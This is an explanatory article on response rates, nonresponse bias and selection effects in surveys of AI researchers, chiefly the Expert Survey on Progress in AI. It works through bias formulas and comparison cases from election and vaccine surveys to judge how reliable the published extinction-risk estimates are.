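# Response rates, nonresponse bias and selection effects in surveys of AI researchers

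## How surveys of AI researchers work and what nonresponse means

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts and opinions from people who publish AI research. The organisers usually ask when machines will be able to do the work people now do, and how good or bad the consequences will be. Such surveys go back to at least 2009. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in four waves (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024).

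The ESPAI is best known for its median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. In the 2023 wave, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In the 2024 wave, whose results came out in September 2026, the median on the most general wording was 10%. Yet about 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer, nor did about 90% in 2024. Survey researchers call this nonresponse, and it does little harm if those who didn't answer hold much the same views as those who did. If their views differ, the published figures reflect only the self-selected minority who answered.

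### One invitation, step by step

For the 2023 wave, described in the peer-reviewed paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They searched those papers, other AI papers and further sources for email addresses, and found one for 92% of the names.

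The sampling frame is the list of people the organisers could invite. Errors in the frame are separate from nonresponse. A scientist at an AI company who publishes nothing never gets onto the list, so she is not invited and cannot count as a nonrespondent. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 wave, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A frame can also include people who do not belong in it. In 2024 the organisers received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580, after removing people they had invited by mistake.

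The NeurIPS author received an announcement of the survey on 10 October 2023 and an invitation with a private link on 15 October. The organisers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered her $50, or an equivalent reward such as a charitable donation, for a questionnaire that they estimated would take a median of 16 minutes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an earlier test of the payment on two pilot groups of 1,003 addresses each, taken from the top of a randomly ordered list. Only one group was offered payment. That group answered more often, and the organisers then extended the offer to everyone. If the author ignored the invitation, she received reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. The survey closed on 24 October.

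The table follows the whole list through the same steps, with counts from Grace and colleagues; the losses are simple subtraction.

| Stage of the 2023 wave | People | Lost since the stage before | Name of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on papers from 2022 | about 21,800 | | |
| Email address found | 20,066 | about 1,700 | no contact details |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 | undelivered invitation |
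| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 15,189 | unit nonresponse |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 | unit nonresponse |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 128 | break-off |

About four fifths of the loss comes from people who had a working address but never opened the questionnaire. Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person does not take the survey at all (the "unit" is the person). AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, so unit nonresponse here covers both the 15,189 people who never opened the questionnaire and the 492 who opened it but answered nothing. Those 492 can have seen at most three pages. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, people can look through three pages before they must answer something to continue, and human extinction comes up only on the third.

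These counts don't show whether the 15,189 people never saw the emails or read them and chose not to take part, which makes the survey harder to judge. Every invited person has some probability of answering, which survey researchers call their response propensity. A spam filter or a paper deadline lowers it for people of every opinion, so the mix of opinions among respondents stays roughly the same as among those invited. Impatience with talk of superhuman machines changes that mix, because it lowers response propensity mostly among people who find such talk implausible.

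People who start a survey may still leave part of it unanswered. Stopping before the end is called a break-off, and 128 people, 5% of respondents, broke off in 2023. Continuing but leaving a question blank is called item nonresponse, which was rare. Excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Respondents most often skipped the question about how many years it would take for the occupation of "AI researcher" to become fully automatable, but 90.3% still answered it. One question, about the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), was mandatory. HLMI is the organisers' term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

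The organisers later discard a few answers when they clean the data. They discarded 555 answers to the questions about dates because the 206 people who gave them said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible. They also discarded two answers to the extinction questions.

Unit nonresponse is therefore by far the largest source of missing data, and the one that could cause the largest error. Nonresponse bias is the difference between the result among respondents and the result if everyone invited had answered. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. If only 30% of the 85% who did not respond would have given a probability that high, the figure for all invited researchers would be about 33%, and the bias would be about 14 percentage points. If the nonrespondents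 would have split the same way as the respondents, the bias would be zero, even though 85% of those invited did not respond.

### Questions assigned by lottery

The questionnaire was too long for any one person, so the organisers gave each respondent a random part of it. Each person estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. Some people received the question about HLMI (1,714 usable answers) and others a question about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation (774). For questions about timing, the organisers asked a random half of respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents.

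With this design, a question can have few answers because few respondents were shown it. In a survey with 2,778 respondents, one question about extinction got 655 answers, which could be misread as three quarters of respondents refusing to answer. The organisers had written three versions of the question and showed each respondent only one. The other two versions got 1,321 and 661 answers, so 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of the three. Another question that mentioned extinction went to everyone, and 97% answered it.

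Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question only reduces precision. The 655 were chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of the respondents, and the added uncertainty is easy to calculate. On their version of the question, 41% gave a probability of 10% or more, with a 95% margin of error of just under four percentage points. If all 2,637 people had answered that version, the margin would have been just under two points. More answers reduce this kind of error, but they don't reduce nonresponse bias if they come from the same self-selected group. The margin of error published with a survey's results doesn't include that bias.

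Because chance alone decided who received which version, a clear difference in answers between versions must come from the wording, not from one version having attracted more worried people.

### The extinction questions

All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause named and the time frame. The question that went to everyone instead asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

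| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "future AI advances" as the cause, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Dated: the general question, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Impact of HLMI: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

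None of the four is about extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for severe disempowerment or other disasters. Some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes short of extinction. "A 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore an imprecise summary of their answers.

The medians can also make a small difference look large. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so the control question should draw lower answers than the general one, but its median was twice as high. The share of people who gave 10% or more was 51% on the control question and 47% on the general one, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when slightly more than half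 of them say 10% or more.

The same jump lies behind the best-known change between waves. Portfolio reports that the median on the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. With the three versions combined, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more, and the same calculation for 2023 gives about 47%. The doubled median thus reflects a rise of four or five percentage points in the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, and a fairly mild change in who answers could produce a shift of that size. Answers varied far more within the 2024 wave than between the two waves. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 2024 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

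### Why the silent majority matters

Other writers treat these figures as the opinion of the field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of 241 language models with those of "AI researchers", who are the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023. That wave had 2,778 respondents, and more than five times as many people had a working address and did not reply. Whether the label "AI researchers" is accurate depends on how similar their views are to those of the people who replied.

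Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes the results, but for the framing of the extinction question. That objection would apply even if every invited researcher had replied, and a neutral question would not correct for nonresponse.

Those who worry about selection disagree about its direction. AI Impacts thinks researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI are probably more likely than others to take part, but considers them too few to matter much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both groups often expect advanced AI soon, so too many of either could make the forecast dates too early. On the extinction questions, too many worried respondents would make the published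 probabilities too high, while too many enthusiasts would probably make them too low.

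## When a low response rate biases a result and when it does not

If worried researchers were overrepresented among respondents, the published probabilities would be too high. The size of the error would depend on the share of invited people who answered and on how much their views differed from those of the people who didn't. Organisers can calculate the response rate, but they rarely know the difference in views because they don't have the nonrespondents' answers.

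Write r for the response rate. The mean that everyone invited would have given is r times the respondents' mean plus (1 − r) times the nonrespondents' mean. Subtracting that from the respondents' mean leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

In the 2023 wave of the ESPAI, the response rate was about 15% and the respondents' mean on the general extinction question was 16.2%. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 12%, the bias would be 0.85 × 4.2, or about 3.6 percentage points, and the mean for all invited researchers would be about 12.6%. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 20%, the published mean would be about 3.2 points too low.

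A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a smaller bias. If 60% of people answer a survey and respondents differ from nonrespondents by 10 points, the bias is 4 points, which is more than in the first example.

### Willingness to answer

This expression holds for any survey, but it gives no reason why a gap should arise. A second expression, which survey methodologists usually credit to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem, starts from each person's response propensity. People with a high propensity turn up more often among respondents, so the respondents' mean is roughly an average of everyone's opinion, weighted by propensity. In symbols, with p for propensity and y for opinion, it is the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p. Subtract the plain mean of y, put both terms over the mean of p, and the numerator becomes the mean of p × y minus the product of the two separate means. That is the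 definition of a covariance, so:

bias ≈ (covariance of p and y) ÷ (mean of p)

The covariance is positive if people with higher estimates are more likely to answer, and negative if they are less likely to. It is zero if people's estimates are unrelated to how likely they are to answer. The mean of p is the expected response rate.

The table applies this to an invented list of 10,000 researchers. On the general extinction question, 2,000 of them (the "worried") would answer 40% and the other 8,000 would answer 5%, so the mean for the whole list is 12%.

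| Case | Worried who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Respondents' mean | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal willingness | 15% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 0 |
| Equal willingness, very few answers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 0 |
| Worried more willing | 23% | 13% | 15% | 15.7% | 3.7 |
| Worried more willing, everyone half as keen | 11.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 3.7 |
| Worried more willing, extra effort reaches mainly them | 40% | 15% | 20% | 19% | 7 |
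| Worried more willing, most people answer | 90% | 50% | 58% | 15.9% | 3.9 |

If everyone is equally likely to respond, even a survey with a 2% response rate gives the right answer on average, though with more noise. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the bias depends on how many times as likely they are to do so as the others (the selection ratio). Halving everyone's probability of responding changes neither this ratio nor the bias, because the bias equals the covariance between response propensity and the survey answer divided by the mean propensity, and both of these halve.

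The fall in the ESPAI's response rate between 2023 and 2024 added bias if willingness to respond fell faster among unworried researchers than among worried ones, but not if it fell in the same proportion among researchers of every opinion. The two response rates can't show which happened, because they would be the same in either case.

The covariance, and therefore the bias, can differ between questions in the same survey. In the invented survey, the result for the extinction question was 3.7 points off, but a question on which worried researchers and the others have the same mix of views would be unbiased. For the same reason, similar response rates across groups give only limited reassurance. Grace and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. This makes it less likely that differences between those groups distorted the results, but within each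 group, worried researchers could still have been more likely to respond than their colleagues.

### Evidence from surveys in general

Methodologists can measure nonresponse bias only where they know something about the people who didn't answer. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies designed to measure it, some of which used sampling frames that already held information on everyone listed. Across the studies' 959 estimates of bias, the paper found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates. Groves had come to much the same view in a 2006 article on household surveys.

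In *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), more than a dozen survey methodologists called nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error. They also complained that survey researchers had taught themselves and the public to judge a survey's quality by its response rate.

One of them, Roger Tourangeau, later reanalyzed the same 959 estimates with J. Michael Brick, as described in the blog post *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017). Brick and Tourangeau objected that the estimates are not independent, because they come from only 59 surveys. They therefore combined the biases within each survey into a single score and compared surveys with one another. On that basis they disputed that the link between response rate and bias is so weak, although their results depended somewhat on how they built the score.

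The two analyses are compatible. Averaging over a survey's questions removes the differences between them, which makes a link between bias and response rate easier to see. The response rate may therefore help in judging a survey as a whole, but it is much less informative about a single figure, such as the ESPAI's extinction median, which could be far more or far less biased than the survey's average.

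*Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey* (Keeter et al., 2000) tested this more directly by giving the same telephone questionnaire to two random samples of Americans. For the "standard" survey, interviewers called for five days and questioned adults who were at home. For the "rigorous" survey, they called for eight weeks and chose at random among all the adults in each household. The response rates were 36.0% and 60.6%, but the two surveys produced similar results across 91 comparisons.

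The extra effort changed little. But even the rigorous survey missed about 39% of its sample, and if those people differed from everyone else, both surveys would share the resulting error and comparing the two could not reveal it. The result supports only the conclusion that the people added by eight weeks of calling were much like those who answered in the first few days.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no proof that raising a survey's response rate automatically reduces its bias. They warned that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may even increase the bias of some estimates. In the invented list, for example, if reminders bring in mainly worried people, the response rate rises from 15% to 20% while the bias nearly doubles.

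Telephone polls with low response rates can also be seriously biased. According to the Pew Research Center, they overstate the share of American adults who took part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 points. Pew found no comparable bias on party allegiance or religious affiliation. This is probably because people who join clubs and volunteer are also more willing to answer a poll, whereas Democrats and Republicans are about equally willing. Pew could detect the error only because large surveys with high response rates, many of them done in person, cover the same subjects.

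A low response rate may bias answers about extinction risk, as it did answers about club membership in Pew's comparison, or it may not, as with party allegiance. It would bias them if interest in the subject (topic salience) makes researchers both more likely to respond and more worried. This can't be checked the way Pew checked its results, because no high-response survey of AI researchers exists.

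### What a large number of answers is worth

Most of this research asks how much harm a low response rate does. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng asked how much good a large number of answers does when people select themselves. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes the covariance expression and replaces each person's probability of answering with what the person did, 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. This makes the expression exact. He then rewrites the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives:

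error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who answered, which equals the response rate if the population is the list of people invited. The standard deviation of opinions in the population is σ, and ρ is the correlation, across that population, between whether a person answered and the numerical value of their opinion. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error above gives the size of the random sample that would be just as inaccurate as the self-selected one, which is the effective sample size:

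effective sample size ≈ [f/(1 − f)] ÷ ρ²

With f = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is about 71 people. The formula doesn't include the number of answers, so at that correlation, 2,778 answers from about 18,500 people would be roughly as accurate as a random sample of 71, and so would 277,800 answers from 1.85 million people.

Even if ρ were only 0.05, the 2023 share of respondents giving 10% or more on the general extinction question (47%) would be about six points too high, and the figure for all invited researchers would be about 41%. A modest difference in willingness to respond would produce this bias, with about 17% of the people with such high estimates answering, compared with 13.5% of the rest.

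Meng uses 0.05 only as an illustration. Nobody knows whether the real correlation, ρ, is that large, or even whether it is positive. He explains that researchers can't calculate it from a survey's own answers because the sample contains no nonrespondents to compare with the respondents. If they could, they could also calculate the error and subtract it.

The correlation can be measured when the true result is known from another source, as it is after an election. Using a large survey of American voters from 2016, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which means that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. He calculated that, with a correlation that small, the stated preferences of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The error would be around 2.5 points, which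 would matter little in most surveys but is enough to call a close election wrongly. The margin of error for 2.3 million answers, by contrast, is less than a tenth of a point.

### Vaccine surveys that were precisely wrong

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted COVID-19 vaccine doses, which made another such check possible. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with the share of adults in three online surveys who said they had received a first dose.

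| Survey | Answers | Share of invited people who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

The largest survey was the least accurate. Its margin of error was too small to see on a chart, yet by April 2021 its effective sample size had dropped below 10. The smallest survey had much wider margins, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Errors in the CDC's count could in principle explain part of the gap, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10%.

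In these three surveys, low participation goes with large errors, but the surveys also differ in many other ways. Facebook showed its invitation to people scrolling through their news feeds. Ipsos invited members of a standing panel, which it had recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and lent tablets to people without internet access. Its 50% response rate counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel. A small sample does not protect against bias either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure.

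Weighting the larger surveys to match the population on known characteristics did not make them accurate. The Census Bureau weighted its answers by education, race and other characteristics, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Within each group, vaccinated people must have been more likely than unvaccinated people to end up in the data or to report a dose. Bradley and colleagues can't say how much of the error comes from nonresponse, because their measure also includes error from mistaken answers and gaps in the sampling frame.

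The errors were only a few points in January 2021 and grew through the spring. They could have grown without any change in people's willingness to answer. At first, eligibility rules largely decided who could be vaccinated. Vaccination later became a personal choice, and people who choose to be vaccinated may also be more likely to answer surveys. Bias in repeated surveys of AI researchers could grow in the same way, even at a constant response rate, if worry about AI became more closely tied to interest in the subject from one wave to the next.

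Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there collected about 25,000 responses a week, but it overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average and had a median effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey with a random design and about 2,700 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points, with an effective sample size of 9. Yang and colleagues think nonresponse may explain the telephone survey's error, since a random design controls whom the interviewers call but not who agrees to talk.

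They also found that bias distorted estimates of changes over time and gaps between men and women less than estimates of the overall level, because an error that is the same on both sides of a comparison cancels out. In the American data, however, the error kept growing, and both large surveys exaggerated the speed of the campaign. Their rankings of the 50 states barely agreed with the CDC's in March 2021, though the agreement was good by May. Comparisons between waves or groups of AI researchers are therefore probably more reliable than estimates of levels, provided the selection is about the same on each side.

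### Applying these results to AI researchers

The AI surveys face somewhat less danger than the vaccine and election examples, which involve populations of more than 200 million. Meng shows that, for a given correlation ρ, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population. (A standard error is about half the usual margin of error.) According to Bradley and colleagues, the relevant population is the one at the stage where selection begins. If AI Impacts' list was sound and selection began when people ignored the email, that population is the 18,459 working addresses on the list. A correlation of 0.005 puts the American voting estimate about 76 standard errors from the truth. On the AI list, the same correlation would cause an error of less than one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance, but a correlation of 0.05 would put the result nearly seven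 standard errors from the truth.

Meng's formula is compatible with the finding that response rates hardly predict bias, because ρ can change with the response rate. If ρ stays fixed, a falling response rate always increases the bias, since the factor √((1 − f)/f) rises from 0.8 at a response rate of 60% to 2.4 at 15% and 3.0 at 10%. But on the invented list, halving everyone's willingness to answer lowers ρ from about 0.11 to 0.08, just enough to cancel the rise in the other factor. The formulas agree with each other, but it is uncertain whether the people who drop out as a survey's response rate falls are a fair cross-section of those who used to answer.

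A response rate limits how large the bias could be. If the result is a percentage of people, the figure for nonrespondents must be between 0% and 100%. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse on the 1980 General Social Survey, applies this to the 25% nonresponse that was then typical of good face-to-face surveys. If half of the respondents are women, the share among everyone selected must be between 37.5% and 62.5%. The analysis describes such ranges as too wide to be useful unless nonresponse is very small.

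The range between the worst-case bounds is always as wide as the nonresponse rate, so for the ESPAI it was about 85 percentage points in 2023 and 90 in 2024. If AI Impacts had doubled its 2023 response rate to 30%, the range would still have been 70 points wide. Bounds this far apart exclude very little, so estimating the size of the bias requires evidence about who answered and why.

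## Response rates in AI researcher surveys from 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent an early questionnaire about the future of AI to four groups of people in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The response rate depended heavily on which group was invited. It was 10% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 65% among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence. That 55-point difference is five times the fall in the ESPAI's response rate between 2016 and 2024.

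Later surveys mostly used published papers to find researchers to contact. Grace and colleagues did this for the first ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and for the second, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Between the two, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sent the largest mailing, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), to nearly 100,000 AI preprint authors, whose papers were posted online without waiting for peer review. That paper also cites a survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025).

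Where a source gives only counts, the rate in the table is simple division.

| Fielded | Frame | Invited | Answered | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Attendees, philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2012–13 | Attendees, two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2012–13 | Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | Müller and Bostrom |
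| 2012–13 | The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 (ESPAI) | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Grace and colleagues (2018) |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, plus some 2016 respondents | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | AI Impacts |
| 2022 | NLP researchers with at least two recent papers | open call; 6,323 in target group | 327 | 5% | Michael and colleagues |
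| 2023 (ESPAI) | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | AI Impacts |
| Published 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI papers | not given | 2,352 | 8% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints, 2020–24 | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 7.6% or 4.3% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| December 2024 (ESPAI) | 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% | Portfolio |

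Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was 31%, but rates varied widely between groups. Attendees of the three conferences made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who answered, so any result that pools all 170 answers overrepresents people who had chosen to attend a meeting on the theory of AI or on general intelligence.

The 5% for the NLP survey, unlike a standard response rate, measures how much of the population the survey covered. Michael and colleagues advertised their questionnaire openly and afterwards worked out how many respondents belonged to the group they wanted to describe. NLP researchers who never heard of the survey lower the figure as much as those who saw the advertisement and ignored it, so it is a poor measure of how willing people were to take part.

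Many recent studies of expert opinion on AI have no comparable response rate or invited far fewer people. O'Donovan and colleagues discuss a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a Pew survey of 1,013 experts, but give a response rate for neither. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 (14%) agreed to talk. This rate was no higher than that of the ESPAI's 2023 mass email, even though the interview invitations were hand-picked.

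### What goes into the fraction

AI Impacts divides the number of respondents by the number of working addresses, which gives the published response rate of 15.0% for 2023. Including the 1,607 addresses that failed gives 13.8%, and dividing by all the names on the papers gives 12.7%.

The highest of these rates best measures willingness to respond, because people who never received the invitation could not accept it. But the results omit these people as well as those who chose not to respond, so 12.7% is the more relevant rate for judging how far the published medians could be from the views of all the authors.

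A response rate also depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their questionnaire. They label it "RR6", one of six response rates defined by the American Association for Public Opinion Research. RR6 includes partly completed questionnaires as well as finished ones, but it doesn't normally include people who open a questionnaire and leave almost at once, so 7.6% may be slightly too high.

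In defending its own survey, AI Impacts gives the same study a response rate of 4% and compares it with the ESPAI's 15%. The 4% matches the 4,260 questionnaires that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed after dropping unfinished ones and those without a "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts is therefore comparing a strict count divided by all addresses with a lenient count divided by working addresses. The next table divides every count by the total number of addresses mailed.

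| Share of all addresses mailed | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | ESPAI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 16.3% | 7.6% | |
| Answered at least one question | 13.8% | | 10.3% |
| Finished | 13.2% | 5.3% | |
| Kept for the analysis | 13.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |

When only finished questionnaires are counted, the 2023 ESPAI's response rate was two and a half times that of O'Donovan and colleagues, rather than nearly four times. Some of the remaining gap has little to do with researchers' willingness to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues took addresses from papers dating back to January 2020, and the older a paper is, the more likely its authors have changed jobs and lost the address printed on it. If a fifth of the addresses no longer worked, excluding them would raise the response rate from 7.6% to 9.5%. O'Donovan and colleagues also paid nothing and sent two reminders,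 while AI Impacts offered $50 and sent four.

Dead email addresses could also make the latest fall in the ESPAI's response rate look larger than it was. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent the 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses, but does not say whether that number includes addresses that failed. If it does, and 8% failed as in 2023, the response rate among working addresses was about 11.2%, and the fall since 2023 was closer to four percentage points than to five.

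### Why 2,052 replies became 1,580

The figure in the title of AI Impacts' 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, excludes 472 respondents whom the organisers had invited by mistake. Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that about a tenth of those contacted replied, but doesn't mention this exclusion.

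Removing people who don't belong in the frame is correct, but it complicates the response rate. The 472 people removed were 23% of everyone who replied, so the list must also have included ineligible people who didn't reply. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives 8.0%, which is too low because it excludes people invited by mistake from the numerator but counts them in the denominator.

The correct response rate is the number of eligible people who answered divided by the number of eligible people invited, but nobody outside the project knows the second number. Estimating it requires an assumption about how likely people invited by mistake were to reply. If they were half as likely to reply as real authors, their 472 replies represent as many invitations as 944 replies from authors would, so the authors' response rate is (1,580 + 944) ÷ 19,874, or 12.7%. Other assumptions give the following rates.

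| Mistaken invitees' willingness, compared with authors' | Mistaken invitees on the list | Authors on the list | Authors' response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as willing | about 2,600 | about 17,300 | 9.1% |
| Equally willing | about 4,600 | about 15,300 | 10.3% |
| Half as willing | about 7,400 | about 12,400 | 12.7% |
| One third as willing | about 9,400 | about 10,500 | 15.1% |

In the last row, authors were as willing to answer in 2024 as in 2023, and the entire fall in the response rate comes from a worse invitation list. Nearly half of the invitations would have to have gone to the wrong people, which is hard to believe. The row above it requires more than a third, which is also a lot, but even a smaller share of misdirected invitations would account for part of the fall.

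The closest row depends on what kind of mistake the organisers made, which Portfolio doesn't explain. If a search for a common name turned up the address of a namesake in another field, the email went to the namesake instead of the real author, and the namesake was probably less inclined to answer than an AI author would have been. If the list instead included AI researchers who had published in the wrong year or at the wrong venue, they would have been about as willing to answer as everyone else, and the authors' rate would be close to 10%.

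The organisers could settle the matter with fairly little effort by picking a few hundred nonrespondents at random from the 2024 list and checking by hand whether they belonged on it. They did something similar for the 2023 wave, when they looked up the details of many nonrespondents to compare them with respondents.

### Why the ESPAI's rate fell

The response rate fell faster after 2023. It went from 21.5% in 2016 to 15.0% in 2023, a relative drop of about 30%, and then fell by roughly as much again in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 waves. A good explanation has to account for this acceleration.

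AI Impacts reports that it expanded from two venues to six in 2023, made "many minor variations" in how it contacted people and found their addresses, and experimented with details such as the size of the payment. It compared response rates under different logos and affiliations and found them similar. But it made the larger changes between waves, when the year, the contact list and the state of AI also changed, so attributing the fall in response rates to any one of them is conjecture.

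The move to six venues is the most visible change, but it explains the least of the decline in response rates. The rate had already fallen from 21% to 17% while AI Impacts was inviting only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and the steepest fall came between two waves that used the same six venues. The four added venues could easily have caused the remaining drop of two percentage points between 2022 and 2023. If they supplied half of the list and NeurIPS and ICML authors still responded at 17%, a 13% response rate among the newly added authors would account for that drop.

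Surveys with longer invitation lists often have lower response rates, and the ESPAI's list grew about elevenfold between 2016 and 2023. Invitees can't tell how many others were invited, so a list's length affects response only indirectly, through things like less care over each address or a wider range of people with weaker ties to the subject. However, the list did not grow between 2023 and 2024.

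Errors in the addresses fit the timing better, because the organisers had to remove many people in 2024 and the counts published for 2023 show no similar removal. It is less clear how much organisers gain by contacting only the authors whose addresses are easiest to find. Bao and colleagues wrote only to corresponding authors, who handle enquiries about a paper and whose addresses it normally prints, and had a response rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to all authors, had a response rate of 7.6%, and conclude that the choice made a negligible difference. This is weak evidence because the two teams also drew on different databases, but it does suggest that accurate addresses matter more than which of a paper's authors receives the email.

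Reminders could explain the fall only if AI Impacts sent fewer, or sent them at worse times. Portfolio places the 2024 wave in December but gives no schedule of reminders to compare with the one for 2023. December is a poor time to reach AI researchers because NeurIPS takes place then and universities close for the holidays, and the earlier waves avoided it. Nobody has tested whether the month affects the response rate.

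Spam filters may explain some of the nonresponse, but their effect is hard to detect. A bounced email produces an error message, but the sender can't tell whether an unanswered email went to a junk folder or was ignored. An unexpected email offering $50 for clicking on a private link also resembles a common type of fraud. In February 2024, between the last two waves, Google and Yahoo tightened their rules for bulk email sent to their users. The timing is consistent with spam filtering having reduced responses, but most academics use university addresses, and each university has its own filter. No wave of the survey has a published estimate of how many invitations ended up as spam. Organisers could estimate this by including a few dozen cooperative colleagues at different institutions in the mailing and asking them where the invitation landed.

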